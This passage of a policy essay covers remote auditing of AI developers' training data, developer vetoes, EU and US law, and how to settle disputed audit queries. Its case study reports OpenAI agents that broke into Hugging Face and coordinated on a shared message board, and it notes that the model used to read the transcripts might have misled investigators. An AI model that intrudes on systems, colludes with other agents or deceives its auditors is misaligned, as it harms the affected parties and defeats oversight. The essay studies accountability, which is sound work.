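For example, if a hiring system may favour one group by at most 5 percentage points, g(f) is the difference in selection rates minus 5. The auditor chooses a starting presumption and an acceptable rate of false alarms, and can then work out how much evidence the test needs. The developer benefits from sharing as little as possible if the auditor presumes that the model complies, but has a reason to open its records if the auditor presumes that it doesn't.

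Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and Casper and colleagues accept that wider access creates a risk of leaks. They differ mainly in what they expect an auditor to know at the start. The statistical test needs a rule g, so it suits an auditor who already knows what to test. Casper and colleagues want access in large part to find failures that nobody has thought to test for.

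Cen and Alur acknowledge that running many tests at once causes statistical problems. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model is perfect. A remote query audit could address this by splitting the records at random. The auditor would explore one half as freely as the developer allows, write down a single question, and test it once on the other half.

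Remote queries weaken the main practical objection to the white-box access that Casper and colleagues want. Their paper mentions OpenMined's approach, which could give an auditor most of the power of that access while the weights stay with the developer. The auditor can prepare tools on a mock model, but it doesn't have the real model's flaws, so the auditor still has to explore the real one and can go only as fast as the developer reviews the queries.

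For Cen and Alur, remote queries make each step beyond black-box access easier, because the auditor can ask for one more piece of evidence, such as the share of training examples from each group, without receiving the dataset. But with black-box access, an auditor can test the public version of a model without relying on the developer's word about which model it is. An answer about training data is equally strong evidence only if the developer can also show that it trained the model on that data.

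## Who approves the questions, and what the law can compel

Someone must approve an auditor's question about training data before it can be answered, and in every trial so far the developer could refuse. Dailymotion and LinkedIn could turn down any query in the Christchurch Call pilots. EleutherAI searched its own dataset and decided what to release, and Google had to agree to the 2026 tests of its Gemini model. In the enclave trial with Anthropic, according to Beers and Toner, both organisations could approve or deny every computation. The UK institute could use its veto only to protect its own questions, not to make Anthropic answer them.

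A developer can use this power by declining to take part, choosing which records to load, rejecting a program, or withholding a result. Any of these would end the pathogen audit, and the public might never learn that anyone had asked for it.

### The excuse that technology removes

Beers and Toner accept that developers had good reasons to refuse access when it put users' data, system security or trade secrets at risk. They argue that privacy technology has removed those reasons, so policymakers can now focus on the law. They suggest protecting auditors from account suspensions and legal reprisals, and requiring developers to cooperate with important research they would rather decline.

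Their example of such a requirement is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill three US senators announced in 2021. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, would vet projects, and social media companies would have to give the chosen researchers internal information. That would end a platform's veto over individual projects, but the bill covers social media companies, so it would not apply to a language model's training data.

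Remote auditing makes it easier to justify legally requiring developers to accept audits, because a legislature no longer has to choose between keeping the data secret and forcing developers to hand it over. But developers have other reasons to refuse, which privacy technology does little to address.

One obstacle is legal liability. Suppose a query shows that a training dataset contains 40,000 pirated books. The technology has worked as intended, because nobody outside the company has seen the text, but the number could help publishers sue. Goyal and colleagues also mention a wave of lawsuits over harm linked to chatbots. A developer's lawyers may well prefer that nobody run such queries. Beers and Toner propose legal protection for auditors, which wouldn't reassure those lawyers. A legislature could stop people from using audit results in court, which would make developers more willing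 to cooperate but would also protect them from the consequences of what the audit found.

Similarly, limiting the form of the answer doesn't prevent embarrassment, because a bare "yes" to the question of whether a chatbot learned from pathogen papers is enough for a headline.

Cost is a fairer objection. Remote queries save travel and some contract work, but the developer has to prepare mock data, run a server and pay people to read code. Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claim that a query would occupy two engineers for a month. A law could cap the hours a developer must spend each year, or make the auditor pay beyond a certain point.

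A developer might reject a query that exposes no private records because the answer could bring liability or embarrassment. Neither is a good basis for a legal right to refuse, since an audit is supposed to find the facts a company would rather not publish. Beers and Toner are therefore right that the law has to require developers to comply, and this requirement is probably more necessary than one would expect from their pilots with willing companies.

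### The investigation at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shows how voluntary access works when the subject is awkward for the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They describe the investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

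On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover. The agreement let the investigators study in detail what the agents did, but it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

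The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received another 1,196, including some duplicates. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for agents that used a shared message board. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

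The investigators had two sets of records, so they could test whether the data was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor could do something similar, without cryptography, wherever two systems record the same events. But both sets came from OpenAI, and the investigators could not take data directly from its systems, so a company that had altered both consistently could have passed the test.

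The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. METR acknowledges it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators, though it noticed no case of this.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the investigation. For example, the investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected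 some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

A remote system would ease some of these limits:

| Limit on the investigation | Effect of a remote system |
|---|---|
| Three people had six days on site | More people could work for longer, from their own offices |
| A model from the company under investigation did most of the reading | Investigators could bring their own model, if the developer allowed it |
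| OpenAI selected the transcripts | No change, unless OpenAI loaded the whole archive and had committed to it earlier |
| Investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down | No change |
| OpenAI agreed to only seven questions and set the dates | No change, because OpenAI would still approve each query |
| OpenAI could redact the report | Little change, though the two sides could agree in advance on which kinds of result to publish |

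It would also take away some of the access the investigators had. They read raw transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had put the datasets together. They could hardly have written useful queries about the message board before they understood how the agents used it.

No law required OpenAI to allow any of this. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in didn't even trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. That assessment was better than none, but OpenAI decided how far it went.

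### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes the strongest existing duty to let researchers study internal data. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. LinkedIn is on the Commission's list of these companies (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so it has a legal duty to give the kind of access it granted voluntarily in the Christchurch pilots. Dailymotion is not on the list. Reddit, which already gives some researchers access with OpenMined's help, joined the list in August 2026.

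Article 40 of the Act lets regulators demand data to check whether a platform complies. It also lets them order a platform to give data to "vetted researchers", who study risks to society such as illegal content or harm to elections. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge.
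2. The regulator in the country where the platform is established has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
3. That regulator also decides how the researcher will get access. The platform can suggest a method, but the suggestion isn't binding.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets.
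5. The regulator decides within another 15 days. If the platform still objects, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides fail to agree.

A platform can therefore object to a question but can't veto it. Under the regulation, commercial considerations such as trade secrets don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify changing how the platform provides it, for example with stricter security. This is close to Beers and Toner's argument.

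The procedure can take nearly eight months if everyone uses the full time allowed, with 16 weeks for the regulator's first decision, about four for the request for changes, and 13 for mediation. An auditor who thinks of a new question after seeing the first results may have to start again if the question needs different data.

#### Secure processing environments

The regulation lets the regulator choose among several forms of access. The platform might send the data to the researchers, or place it in a secure processing environment, run by the platform or a third party, where they can analyse it but not take it away. The environment's operator has to prevent unauthorised copying, give each researcher a separate account, log who uses it, and provide enough computing power for the project. Platforms can't restrict researchers' analytical tools or software libraries unless the regulator's terms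 allow it, which gives researchers much more freedom than a fixed API would.

Such an environment can be much like the Census Bureau's research centres, where visitors see the records. It could also be a remote query system that returns only approved results, since the regulation accepts other arrangements that a platform sets up if they let the researchers achieve their study's purpose. The regulation doesn't require remote analysis, and a regulator might reasonably decide that researchers with an open-ended question need to see some of the data.

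The requirements mostly protect the data from the researchers. The operator doesn't have to show that the platform loaded complete and unaltered records, so a researcher still depends on the platform's honesty. If the platform runs the environment itself, it can also watch what the researchers do. A regulator could avoid this by choosing a third party as the operator.

The regulation requires public disclosures that OpenMined's pilots lacked. Regulators must publish a summary of each request they send to a platform, including the research topic, the type of data and the form of access. Platforms must also publish a catalogue of data that researchers may request. The catalogue needn't be exhaustive, and researchers can ask for data it leaves out.

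#### What counts as data, and who can ask

Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating the word as meaning ready-made, anonymised totals. But the regulation's own examples include what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. An auditor could cite these examples if a platform offered only totals.

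The examples don't include language model training data. The list is open-ended, but a researcher would have to connect the request to one of the risks the Act covers. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that the Act now covers ChatGPT, but OpenAI could argue that a dataset assembled to train a model isn't data about a search engine.

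The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, and that the new duties apply to that function. They expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. OpenAI's deadline for compliance is in January 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. A vetted researcher may therefore soon be able to request logs of what ChatGPT's search function showed people about pathogens. It is much less certain that they could get logs of conversations that involved no search, or find out what the model learned in training.

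Companies that sell audits can't use the researchers' route, because applicants must belong to a research organisation and have no commercial interest in the project. A separate rule covers them, requiring each very large service to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance with the Act. The service chooses the auditors and must give them access to the relevant data and premises.

#### Use so far

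The rules for vetted researchers took effect on 29 October 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, a notice from Bulgaria's communications regulator, CRC. The regulator's decision on an application made that day was not due until late February 2026, so the system has had less than a year to produce results. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, warns in its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, of a high volume of applications for platforms established in Ireland. OpenAI reports under the Act through an Irish company, so requests for ChatGPT's data will probably join that queue.

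The clearest sign of enforcement concerns X, formerly Twitter. *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (Executive Digest, 2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and researcher-access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out. The case shows that the Commission will press a reluctant company, but it concerned data that anyone can already see on the site, so it didn't test whether a regulator can get researchers into a company's internal records. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a September talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, calls Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution.

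### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers language models directly, but it gives powers mainly to the Commission. Outside researchers get only the public summary of training content, which is too broad to show whether a model was trained on a few hundred pathogen papers. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish this summary.

Developers must keep technical documentation that describes where their training data came from and how they filtered it. They must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Article 91 also lets the Commission ask for any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if a very capable model may pose a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API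 or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

These words leave room for remote analysis. The Commission could ask a developer to run an agreed search on its training data and report the count, or have an expert's program test the model inside a secure enclave. But Article 92 refers to access to the model and doesn't mention the training data. A developer might accept that it must answer questions about the data but deny that it must run someone else's code on that data. The Commission or a court would then have to decide whether it must.

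The Act also gives developers a reason to answer truthfully. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for refusing a request or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In OpenMined's simplest setup, a developer can type in a false number with no obvious penalty. If the developer gave the same number to the Commission and a former employee later exposed it, the company could be fined billions. Because fines don't detect lies, they work best alongside technical checks that make lies more likely to be discovered.

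The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to test it. An auditor outside government can use that power only by persuading the Commission to act or by becoming one of its appointed experts.

### Promises and proposals in the United States

The United States relies more on companies' promises. The six companies voluntarily agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but the agreement does not specify what the auditors may examine. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline, so a company could sign its first audit contract before the standards exist. Because the standards are for internal controls, they may barely address whether an auditor can query training data.

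In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger arrangement, in which the law would require outside testing of frontier models and place evaluators inside the laboratories. Goyal and colleagues describe the choice between a few embedded evaluators, who can have a great deal of access, and a larger number of outside auditors, who can be more independent but see less.

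Embedded evaluators, who work inside the laboratory but not for the developer, could also make remote queries more useful. They could read the documents that a search flags and report how many are really about pathogens. They could check that the program ran on the dataset the company trains on, and review queries without sharing the company's interest in refusing them. Outside auditors could ask new questions that evaluators who spend every day in the laboratory might no longer think of. Nobody has tried this combination, and its success would depend on who employs the evaluators and whether they can publish a disagreement with the company.

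### What access frontier auditors would need

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four levels of audit. Each level gives auditors more access and lets them rely less on the company's word. The access to training data and records increases as follows:

| Level | What the auditor learns about training | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's written statements about its training process | $300,000–600,000 |
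| 2, moderate | Parts of the training data, samples of training logs, and records of how the company used its computing power | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | The training data, and detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | The same, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

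Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

At the first level, the answer to the pathogen question still rests on the developer's own account of its filtering. At the second, the auditor sees some of the data, but a sample would probably miss a small number of pathogen papers. A remote search could cover the whole dataset while the auditor reads only the sample. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to load the right data, which is acceptable at this level, where Brundage and colleagues assume the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Only the third and fourth levels are meant to catch serious deception, and they require the kind of evidence that commitments, training transcripts and attestation might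 one day supply.

Brundage and colleagues also want independent mediators to resolve disputes over access quickly. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. When a company won't show its bank statements, its auditor qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, rather than assuming the money is there. Similarly, if a developer rejected an AI auditor's pathogen query, the auditor would report that it could not confirm the filtering. The developer can still veto queries, but doing so hurts it if customers, insurers or regulators care about the auditor's opinion.

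### Who should decide a disputed query

Having the developer approve queries is the quickest method, and the developer knows best what an answer might reveal. This may be enough for a company that wants an outside check on its own filtering. But it fails for the queries that matter most, because the developer is most likely to refuse when it expects an unfavorable answer.

A regulator can overrule the developer and punish a refusal. But it may be slow and have too few people who can read an auditor's code, and a government may have its own reasons to keep a subject secret, especially one like pathogens or hacking. The procedure under the Digital Services Act suits a two-year research project, but it would have been too slow to help METR, which published its report four weeks after agreeing on its questions.

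An independent review board, like the community board that OpenMined plans for Reddit's data, could be faster and more specialised. Its effectiveness depends largely on who appoints its members and whether its decisions bind the company. If the company can ignore the board, the board can still embarrass it by publishing the questions it approved, but this isn't very different from needing the company's consent.

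The two sides could instead approve types of question in advance. A contract or law might let an auditor count the documents that match a search list, rounded to the nearest hundred, up to 50 times a year. The developer would have to answer without knowing whether the result would be embarrassing, and nobody would wait for a review of each query. But a developer that knows the permitted questions can prepare for them, and the approved types won't include a question that nobody has thought of yet. An auditor could also use an approved count to map the developer's sources, so somebody would still have to check the search lists.

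These methods work better together. Routine queries could run under the advance approval, and only new or disputed ones would go to a board. The board would have perhaps ten working days to decide, and its decisions could be appealed to a regulator. The software can enforce part of this if the developer, the auditor and the board each hold a key, and any two keys can start a query. The developer and the auditor can then run whatever they agree on. If the developer refuses, the auditor has to persuade the board, so neither side has a veto. The limits on the form of the answers and the privacy budget would have to apply whichever keys were used, or the auditor and the board could together extract the whole dataset.

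Keys can't stop a developer from unplugging the server, so the arrangement needs a law or contract with penalties. It also needs a public record of every refusal and the reason for it. Few people would object if a developer refused one query in fifty to protect a trade secret, but if it refused every query about pathogens, readers of the record could suspect it was hiding something.
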